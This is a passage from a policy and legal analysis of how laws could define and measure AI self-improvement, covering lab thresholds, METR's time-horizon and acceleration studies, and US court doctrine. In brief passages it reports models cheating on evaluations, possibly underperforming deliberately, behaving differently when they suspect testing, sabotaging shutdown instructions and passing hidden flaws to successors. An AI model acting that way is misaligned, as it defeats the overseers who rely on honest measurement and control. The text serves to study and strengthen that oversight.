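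OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires a fivefold speed-up in AI progress, sustained for "several months". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises it as too late and too vague, estimating that about three years of progress would accumulate before the threshold applied. That estimate implies about seven months at the faster rate. If "several months" means three, only 15 months of progress would accumulate. The framework allows either reading, and it doesn't define a generation of model. A company can work with these ambiguities in a document that it interprets and amends itself, but a regulator would have to prove in a dispute that, for example, progress in the fifth month was fast enough.

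Clymer and colleagues define Threshold One more cleverly, without counting tasks. AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering if the laboratory would lose more by giving up the agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This threshold is easy to pass. If staff produce four times as much with AI, giving it up would reduce output by three-quarters, while losing half the staff would reduce it by about half. Any gain above a doubling would be enough. Anthropic thinks its true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, but the company has probably crossed the threshold, even though its people still choose the problems and judge the results.

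Threshold Two is closer to the disaster that lawmakers have in mind. With help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, the agents must be able to develop abilities that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They must do so with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. All these numbers describe a situation that has not yet occurred, and Clymer and colleagues propose no way to measure it. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and that description also fits most of the table.

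The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, objects that there is no agreed definition or measure of what lawmakers want to regulate. Anthropic has found measurement difficult, though it knows its models and the work of AI researchers better than any court would. Its policy once had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

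But lawmakers can define a word before everyone agrees on its meaning. Nevada defined an autonomous car six years before it adopted the engineers' standard. A legislature can't create a reliable test by voting, so the objection is strongest against laws that apply only to models with a certain capability. A rule based on activity needs narrower agreement, about which model did which job. Amodei's version still needs some measure of "significantly greater", but comparing two models on the same tests is easier than deciding whether one could replace a research department.

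### Four kinds of work

The table applies four of the definitions to four cases, treating the Monitoring Act's phrase as though it were part of a ban.

| Case | The Monitoring Act's phrase | Amodei's waiting period | Anthropic's threshold | Threshold One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tuning of training settings | Yes, if the tuner counts as AI | Only if a new, much stronger model does it | No | No |
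| Coding assistant | Arguably | Only if it runs on such a model | No | Depends on how much the staff rely on it |
| Agents write most of the code, under review | Yes | Only if they run on such a model | Not unless progress has doubled | Probably |
| Research loop that nobody reviews | Yes | Only until the wait ends | Only if it matches the staff or doubles progress | Only if the laboratory relies on it |

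In automatic tuning, a program tries a thousand learning rates overnight and keeps the one with the best score. Laboratories and students have done this for years, and no sensible law would forbid it. But the task alone doesn't show that the tuning is harmless. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is also a search against a fixed score. The Monitoring Act's phrase can't distinguish it from the overnight script, but a waiting period can, because whether it applies depends on which model does the searching.

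A researcher types half a function, and a coding assistant suggests the rest, which the researcher can accept or reject. Amodei's rule would forbid this if the function belonged to the training code for the next frontier model and the assistant ran on the newest one. The rule seems too broad here, but it does little harm while the wait is short, because the researcher can use last month's model. An agency that extended the wait to a year would have to think harder about exempting such help. A bank's programmers could use the new model during the wait, because they aren't building frontier models.

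In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers directed and reviewed it. The Monitoring Act's phrase covers this practice, but Anthropic's own threshold probably doesn't, because the company still needs its researchers to set goals. Both results seem wrong for a law. A ban based on the Act's phrase would stop work that people supervise, while a rule that applied only after AI had fully replaced researchers would not cover the period when supervision was declining. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, so its engineers have a reason to review less. Its automated reviewer is a safeguard, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot site. But it doesn't help any person understand what changed, and Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep that understanding.

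In an unreviewed research loop, AI agents propose changes to the training method, test them, adopt the ones that score best and train a successor, which then runs the loop. Anthropic's threshold covers this only if the loop is good enough to replace the company's staff or has doubled the pace of progress. A loop that meets neither condition could still pass a hidden flaw from one model to the next, and *When AI builds itself* describes how rare misbehaviour could compound in this way.

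Amodei's waiting period forbids the self-improvement loop from using the newest model for 60 to 90 days and then allows it. A company could comply and still run full recursive self-improvement, at about four to six generations a year if training took no time. Amodei proposed the waiting period to prevent exactly this, but it would not do so alone. Risk assessments and the evaluators inside the company might catch it.

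### Naming the decisions that people must make

A drafter could fill that gap by saying which human acts are still required. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that any definition of autonomous self-improvement has to specify how much humans are involved and where. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line of this kind, under which no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. Read strictly, the red line would also require a person to assist with the overnight tuning script.

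A statute could be more selective and list decisions in the development of a frontier model that a named employee must make. The evidence above supports three candidates: starting a large training run, letting a new model work on its successors (the point where Amodei's wait begins), and changing the tests that decide whether a model is better or safe. Chen and colleagues see the greatest danger where a loop can rewrite those tests. Unreviewed self-improvement would then mean taking any of these steps without that employee's recorded decision.

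Such a definition excludes tuning scripts and coding assistants, and it covers self-improvement loops regardless of how well they work. A model's capability matters only for identifying frontier models. A company could check its compliance before acting, and an inspector could ask for the records.

Human approval could also become a formality, with one manager approving forty changes a day on the advice of the system that proposed them. American law makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts partly to discourage signing without checking, and a statute could attach similar liability to these approvals. An inspector could use the Monitoring Act's estimate of unreviewed work to check whether the approvals rested on anything that people had read. But waiting for a person slows a laboratory whose competitors may not be waiting, so companies would push for the least demanding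 definition of "decision" they could get.

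## Can these capabilities be measured well enough to enforce a definition?

An inspector can check a company's records to see whether a named employee approved a training run, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it can do an AI researcher's job or evade its developer's controls. A capability definition can be enforced against a company only if a suitable test exists. Two honest testers should reach the same verdict using that test, the developer should not be able to deliberately lower the score, and the result has to arrive before the decision it governs, such as whether to release the model or use it to develop its successor.

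### How long a task can the model finish?

The closest thing to a standard measure of AI agents is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only experts' estimates.
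2. It connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks.
3. The model makes six attempts at each task. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time, and finds where the prediction crosses 50%.

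The curve has roughly this form, where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If h is four hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks.

People misread the term "time horizon." A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish such tasks much faster than people do, so a law on systems that "operate autonomously for extended periods" could not simply use this figure.

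Within its range, the measure is fairly reproducible. METR publishes its data, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) rebuilds METR's chart from that data before criticising it and fitting its own models. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

The estimate becomes less reliable when a model can do nearly every task in the collection, because the curve then has to cross 50% beyond most of the data. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released soon after the enlargement, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed the human times for those more often than for shorter ones. Understanding AI quoted METR's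 David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

Choices in the analysis also matter more for models with long time horizons. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%. Under a law with a 14-hour threshold, an AI model rated at 15 hours could have dropped to 12 and no longer been covered, even though the AI model itself had not changed.

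METR has since added tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the November 2026 results, concludes that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks come closer to testing the judgement that research requires, but a person has to mark them, so two honest testers could more easily disagree about a score.

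Testers could disagree even more if they used different tasks. OpenAI and Google have published figures for the length of tasks their models complete in the companies' own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, both at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure those horizons itself, so the gap doesn't prove METR wrong. But a statute about models that "can complete a week of skilled work" could cover or miss the same model depending on whose tasks the tester used.

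A time-horizon test takes at least one to two weeks. That would fit easily inside a 60-day waiting period such as Amodei's, but a developer that puts a new model to work on the day training ends would be using it before the result is known. METR also mostly publishes results for models already on sale, and has skipped some of those.

### Which tools count as part of the model?

A model on its own only produces text. METR tests the model together with a scaffold, a token budget (a cap on how much text it may read and write) and a number of attempts, each of which affects the score.

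METR's results for GPT-5 show how much the number of attempts matters. The model's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A single attempt at one of these tasks therefore succeeds about half the time, but a user who can pay for many attempts and recognise a correct answer would succeed on closer to two-thirds of them. Both figures are fair measures of what GPT-5 can do.

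A statute could use "capable of" in at least three ways. It could refer to the product as sold, but then a customer could exceed the legal limit the next day with a better scaffold. It could refer to anything the model might do with tools that someone may later invent, which nobody can test. Or it could refer to the best result that a competent tester gets with the tools available on a given date and a stated budget. An agency could apply only the last definition, and it would have to retest models because scaffolds improve even when the model stays the same. The maraging-steel entry settled the same question for metal that a buyer might harden later, but the effects of heat treatment on steel are known in advance, unlike the effects of a new scaffold on a model.

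A developer who wants a low score could give the testers a poor scaffold or too small a budget. METR guards against this by tuning the scaffold itself and checking whether the budget was sufficient. It is harder to rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR tested GPT-5 before release, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review also found many cases of cheating. METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, and a regulator would need the power to check such answers. Models also increasingly suspect when they are being tested, so a good result may partly reflect how they behave when they think someone is watching.

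### Asking researchers and counting code

Companies have often measured automated AI research just by asking their staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in the spring of 2026 as probably too high. An earlier survey of heavy users found a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold, according to a thread quoted in *wunan's Shortform*. The mean would exceed a legal threshold of 2.5 and the median would not, so the verdict would depend on which one the tester used.

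METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May and did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR wrote that the survey results gave little evidence about risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge such things.

The best-known example is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to save time, and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

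A trial like this is the strongest evidence of a speed-up, since it compares the same kind of work with and without AI and doesn't rely on anybody's impressions. But it is slow, and by the time METR published, newer tools had replaced the ones it had tested. When METR tried again, many programmers declined to take part or held back tasks because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which biased the comparison. A company whose engineers refuse to work without AI would have trouble running such a trial.

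Counting output is quicker, since a company can read it from its logs every day. But in August 2026, when Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's merged code, the company did not think AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. These figures measure activity, which can rise a lot without research going much faster.

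Still, two auditors with the same logs and the same counting rules would get the same number. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of AI research that AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. A disclosure rule like the one in the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act could use such measurements if the agency wrote the counting rules. Otherwise, a company could lower its reported AI share by crediting an AI's work to the engineer who started it.

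Surveys, counts and measures of progress can give very different numbers for the same laboratory without any of them being wrong. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how. With the yearly gains assumed in Anthropic's policy, the argument goes like this:

1. Progress at twice the normal rate is 81-fold a year. If compute still contributes threefold, algorithms must contribute 27-fold instead of their usual threefold, which is three years' worth in one. Cotra allows for two to three times the normal rate.
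2. Researchers find better algorithms by thinking and by running experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of computers grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, so after some months the necessary increase is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about twelvefold by then. The agreement is suggestive, but the second step rests on a very simple economic model, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Definitions based on "a tenfold increase in research productivity" and "a doubling of the rate of progress" might describe the same company in the same month.

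### Indices that combine many benchmarks

A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model needn't take every test to get a score. Examiners use the same method to compare pupils who sat different papers. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones because the two sets of benchmarks overlap too little.

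Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. The interval is almost nine points wide, more than the seven-point gap between Anthropic's best public and unreleased models on Anthropic's own index. A comparison of two models on identical tests is more precise than either score alone, but an agency deciding whether a model had "significantly greater capabilities" could still easily face a difference no bigger than the measurement error.

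An index works less well for measuring speed. Saying that progress has doubled in speed assumes that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down, which is hard to establish. The usual method fits one straight line to the scores before some date and another to those after it, and compares the slopes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the same index implied a speed-up of either 1.86 or 4.28 times for the jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

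The developer also controls much of the data, because it decides which private benchmarks to run on which models and how hard to try on each. This needn't involve dishonesty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an estimate of about 1.7 became 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. The case would have looked weaker to anyone who considered only models on sale.

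OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using a simpler measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A developer can calculate loss exactly, before reinforcement learning begins.

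Responding for Anthropic, Kaplan published the company's own loss curve but listed three drawbacks, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). He said that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, that a developer can shift the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. Each company also calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not the figures. Loss would be a poor test by itself, for much the same reason as training compute. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

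### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far to measure automated AI research took place inside one company, Anthropic. METR kept a small team there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reported that the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

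METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals.

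Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly because of automation. The investigation was careful but could not show whether Anthropic had met the threshold, which falls in the middle of the interval. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought that it already had.

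The word "because" raises a further problem, since it requires an estimate of how much AI contributed. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's policy avoids this calculation because it requires only that automation be a plausible cause, but a statute that required AI to have caused a doubling would depend on it.

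The public can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted it, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and which of its conclusions depended on them. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an official who could read all of it might still be unsure.

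The company's wording also matters when a figure is this close to a threshold. Anthropic's public August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

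The verdict also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. It was published on 5 November, almost four months later. Establishing a rate of progress takes months of data, so a rule triggered by acceleration will usually apply to a company some time after the acceleration began. Testing a particular model doesn't involve this delay, which is a reason to prefer rules about which model does which job.

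### Acting on an uncertain measurement

Other regulators rarely have perfect measurements either. In England and Wales, the drink-driving limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath. The police take two samples, use the lower, and don't normally charge anyone below 40. That margin protects drivers from errors in the machine. With medicines, the uncertainty counts against the manufacturer, which has to show that its drug works and is safe enough. An inconclusive trial keeps the drug off the market.

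Assigning the burden of proof can settle a case that the measurement leaves open. Suppose a law covers models with a time horizon of 20 hours or more. If the government had to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably above that threshold, an estimate of 12 hours would not be enough. If Anthropic had to show with 95% confidence that the model was below it, an interval reaching 66 hours would mean the law covered the model. Developers benefit from poor tests under the first rule, but the second gives them a reason to pay for better ones, because less precise results would bring more of their models under the law.

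The comparison with breath tests is limited because their margin is about 14%, while the Opus interval spans a factor of more than twelve. A margin that wide would cover many harmless models or miss many capable ones. Margins also can't settle disagreements about method. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from different ways of analysing the same scores, and an agency would have to choose the models, the baseline period and the formula before it saw the results.

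Regulators often specify the test method for this reason. Car emissions law set out the laboratory test in detail, which made results comparable but the test easier to cheat. In 2015 American officials revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls during it. The European Union responded by adding tests on real roads. Road results vary more, so at first it let new diesel models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. An AI regulator could similarly keep its test tasks secret, check scores against records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and allow a wider margin for those records. It would have to replace the tasks often. METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, and by May it was warning about measurements at the top of the collection's range.

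The amount of error a test can tolerate depends on the consequences of its result. If crossing a threshold requires a company to let evaluators in for eleven weeks, a false alarm takes up some staff time and leads to some awkward interviews. If it blocks the release of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the company will contest the scaffold, the task list and every other choice the testers made.

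## Would courts accept an imprecise definition?

A company that loses the argument over a test score can still challenge the definition behind the test. In an American court, it could argue that the words are too vague to enforce, that the agency has misread them, that Congress left too much to the agency, or that the law restricts speech. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments for a law on the most capable AI models, so the best guide is how judges have treated imprecise definitions in other laws.

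### Roach clips and shutdown orders

In 1978 an ordinance in Hoffman Estates, a village in Illinois, began requiring shops to hold a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside, which sold pipes, rolling papers and clips for holding the end of a marijuana cigarette, sued before the village had tried to punish it. Village officials gave confused testimony about which items the ordinance covered, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982).

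The US Supreme Court requires some laws to give clearer warning than others. It tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can read the law before they act and ask officials what it means. It is also more lenient when the penalties are civil, or when the law punishes only people who knew or intended what they were doing. It is stricter when a law threatens free speech.

Flipside had challenged the whole ordinance, which lawyers call a facial challenge. The Court held that when a law doesn't restrict protected speech, such a challenge succeeds only if the law is vague in all its applications. The police chief had never seen anyone use a roach clip for anything except smoking cannabis, so the ordinance clearly covered part of Flipside's stock. The shop therefore couldn't rely on harder cases, such as a paper clip displayed next to *Rolling Stone* magazine.

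A court would similarly reject an AI company's challenge to the Kill Switch Act's entire definition of a covered incident, because a system that sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction clearly qualifies. The court could leave the meaning of "another high-stakes context" undecided until the government penalised somebody under that phrase.

A definition can be too broad and still be clear. The justices noted that if a state court read the ordinance to cover every pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could complain that the village had never meant to include them, but not that the law was vague. Similarly, S. 2938 counts any behaviour contrary to instructions as a loss of control, which fairly clearly covers a chatbot that answers in the wrong language. Fixing a definition that is too broad usually takes an amendment, because judges won't strike down a business regulation merely for being unwise.

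### Prison terms and large fines

Courts tolerate much less imprecision when people can go to prison. A federal law set a 15-year minimum sentence for illegally possessing a gun after three convictions for a "violent felony". The definition included any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply that clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and decide whether it was risky enough. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the clause down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) because judges had no reliable way to do either.

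The clause failed only because it combined an imprecise standard of risk with an imagined case. Applying such a standard to real events is quite different, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) explained. The majority also held that a vague provision does not survive merely because it clearly covers some conduct. That holding weakens the rule that defeated Flipside, though courts have not settled how far it applies to business regulation.

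S. 2938's definition of superintelligence has both of the faults the Court found in *Johnson*. An official must imagine how a system would behave after a modification nobody has made, and then decide whether it "could plausibly circumvent human control". The bill uses the definition only for advice to Congress, but a court would probably strike down a criminal ban that copied it.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is easier to defend. The phrase "foreseeable and material" is loose, but it applies to the developer's actual models, and the law sets numerical minimums for the harm. The penalties are civil, up to $1 million per violation. A company could still object that estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened is closer to judging an imagined case than a real event.

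Courts can apply the strict vagueness test even when a penalty is civil. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful resident with two burglary convictions, under a clause much like the one in *Johnson*. It argued that a looser test applied because deportation is a civil matter. Four justices concluded that the criminal standard applied because deportation is so severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the fifth vote and went further, writing that people are owed fair notice in civil cases generally. He pointed out that civil penalties now include confiscatory fines and the loss of professional licences, and are often harsher than the punishment for minor crimes.

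A company facing penalties of $2 million a day under the Kill Switch Act, or an order to shut down its main product, would quote that passage. It might not help much, because no other justice joined the opinion and a fine on a corporation is much less severe than exile. But the larger the penalty, the less a drafter can count on the leniency that Hoffman Estates received.

### Knowledge and advance rulings

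In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago ordinance against loitering with gang members. The lead opinion contrasted the ordinance, a criminal law that required no guilty state of mind, with the Hoffman Estates rule on items "marketed for use", which depended on the shopkeeper's own intention and therefore on something the shopkeeper knew.

The Kill Switch Act requires companies to report only incidents they know about. That protects a company that never noticed an incident, but not one that knew every fact and couldn't tell whether the facts amounted to a "loss-of-control scenario". Whether they do depends on the system's goal, and a developer may be unsure of that, as OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in showed. A definition based on an act, such as copying weights to an outside computer, gives much fairer warning, because a company that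 knows the facts also knows whether the definition covers them.

Officials can cure some vagueness by answering questions in advance. The village of Hoffman Estates had a procedure for requesting an interpretation, and Flipside sued without using it. Exporters can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify a product before they ship it. An AI statute could give developers the same right. Under Amodei's waiting period, a developer could submit its new model's scores and ask whether the capabilities were "significantly greater". A written answer would protect the developer, and published answers would gradually define the phrase.

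### Who decides what an unclear word means

Even if a definition is clear enough to survive, somebody has to settle the doubtful cases. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses a dispute over motors to explain the effect of *Loper Bright*. A federal statute let the Energy Department set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. A court upheld the definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

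Today a judge would compare the two definitions and choose the one that better fits the statute, unless Congress had given that choice to the department. The department could argue that the power to set standards for small motors implies a power to define them. After *Loper Bright*, that argument is less likely to succeed than the argument that won in 2011.

The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security redefine some terms, but not "operator". If the department issued a rule that a criminal who has built a service on a commercial model is not its "operator", the rule would close the gap in the bill's treatment of stolen weights, but a judge would treat the department's reading as one side's argument. The company could also argue that Congress delegated other definitions and chose not to delegate this one. "Structured testing", the phrase that would probably excuse the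 Hugging Face break-in, has the same problem.

Judges may still find an agency's reading of a law persuasive. Under *Loper Bright*, they give the most respect to readings that the agency adopted soon after the law passed and has kept ever since. An agency could more easily keep the same reading of "small electric motor" than of "frontier model", which it would have to revise as models improved. Each revision would make its reading less persuasive.

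The decision binds federal courts reviewing federal agencies, so it doesn't govern the undefined term "loss of control" in SB 53. California's judges already use their own judgement on such questions and give an agency's view whatever weight the circumstances justify.

Express delegation largely solves the problem, but its wording matters. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Institute's paper describes a hypothetical statute that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security set the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The Bureau relies on training compute as the condition for ten years, until somebody builds a new kind of system that needs very little. When the Bureau adds a capability test, a company sues, arguing that Congress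 never clearly approved licensing on such subjective grounds.

Ten years now looks generous, since most of this year's Claude models fell below 10^26 operations. If a statute let an agency adjust only the compute figure, the agency could not switch to benchmarks or research spending. Drafters who want to allow that switch should name the kinds of measure the agency may use.

Congress would also have to delegate the authority to license AI models or classify AI research. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that no federal agency now has it.

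### How much Congress must tell the agency

Congress cannot hand over its power to make laws, so when it delegates authority to an agency, it must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The latest test of that rule concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which charges telephone carriers for a fund that helps rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. In the first quarter of 2022 the charge was 25.2% of the revenue subject to it. A nonprofit called Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given away its taxing power without setting a limit.

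In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, by six votes to three, a claim that Congress had given an agency too much power. Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its power, and it must give more guidance as the power grows. An agency needs very little guidance to define a "country elevator" for grain, but much more to make a rule that affects the whole economy.

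Consumers' Research wanted a numerical cap on what the FCC could collect. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that a $5 trillion cap would meet that demand without limiting anything. The statute told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which rules out collecting too much as well as too little. By the same reasoning, Congress doesn't have to put a compute figure in an AI statute itself.

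The majority also approved the statute's description of the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the FCC would revise as technology advanced. Kagan wrote that the programme would have become obsolete long ago if Congress had promised everyone a landline. The FCC's discretion was acceptable because the conditions stayed fixed. It could fund only services that were essential, widely used and affordable, for the groups that Congress had named.

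A drafter could copy that structure almost directly. The statute would describe frontier models as an evolving category and require the agency to revise that category. It would also fix the conditions, for instance that a model must be among the most capable of its time and plausibly able to cause one of several listed harms. The Kill Switch Act's annual redefinition of "covered technology" would be safest with such conditions.

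A nondelegation challenge, which would argue that Congress delegated power without enough guidance, is the least likely to succeed. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of oil without any criterion, and the other let the president approve codes of conduct for entire industries. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The three dissenters in that case would have tightened it, and the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, suggests that lower courts may put more weight on the requirement that Congress give more guidance when it delegates more power. Under that requirement, a statute that created a licensing scheme for the whole AI industry would need to give a good deal of guidance.

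### Code, weights and research as speech

The encryption controls of the 1990s produced the leading cases on whether software is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department said he needed an arms export licence. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. They held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, was expression, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not let a judge review their decisions.

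The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Another appeals court decided a similar case that year, brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department had said that Junger could export a printed chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the same code in electronic form. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code. They added that because code also operates machines, the government may regulate it if officials can show that the harm is real and the rule addresses that harm directly.

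A model's weights are harder to classify. People don't learn ideas by reading billions of numbers, and the Bernstein panel was careful not to say that all software is expression. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. But researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and laboratories make this possible by publishing them. The Junger decision also suggests that code doesn't lose protection because a machine can use it.

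A narrow limit on releasing dangerous weights could probably survive in court, since it would target what the model does for anyone who runs it. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats such a limit as a prior restraint by an agency. An agency that licensed releases would therefore need the safeguards missing in Bernstein's case, including deadlines and prompt review by a judge. It would also need a precise definition, because a vague one would let officials decide who may publish. The January 2025 control on model weights avoided this problem by exempting published weights.

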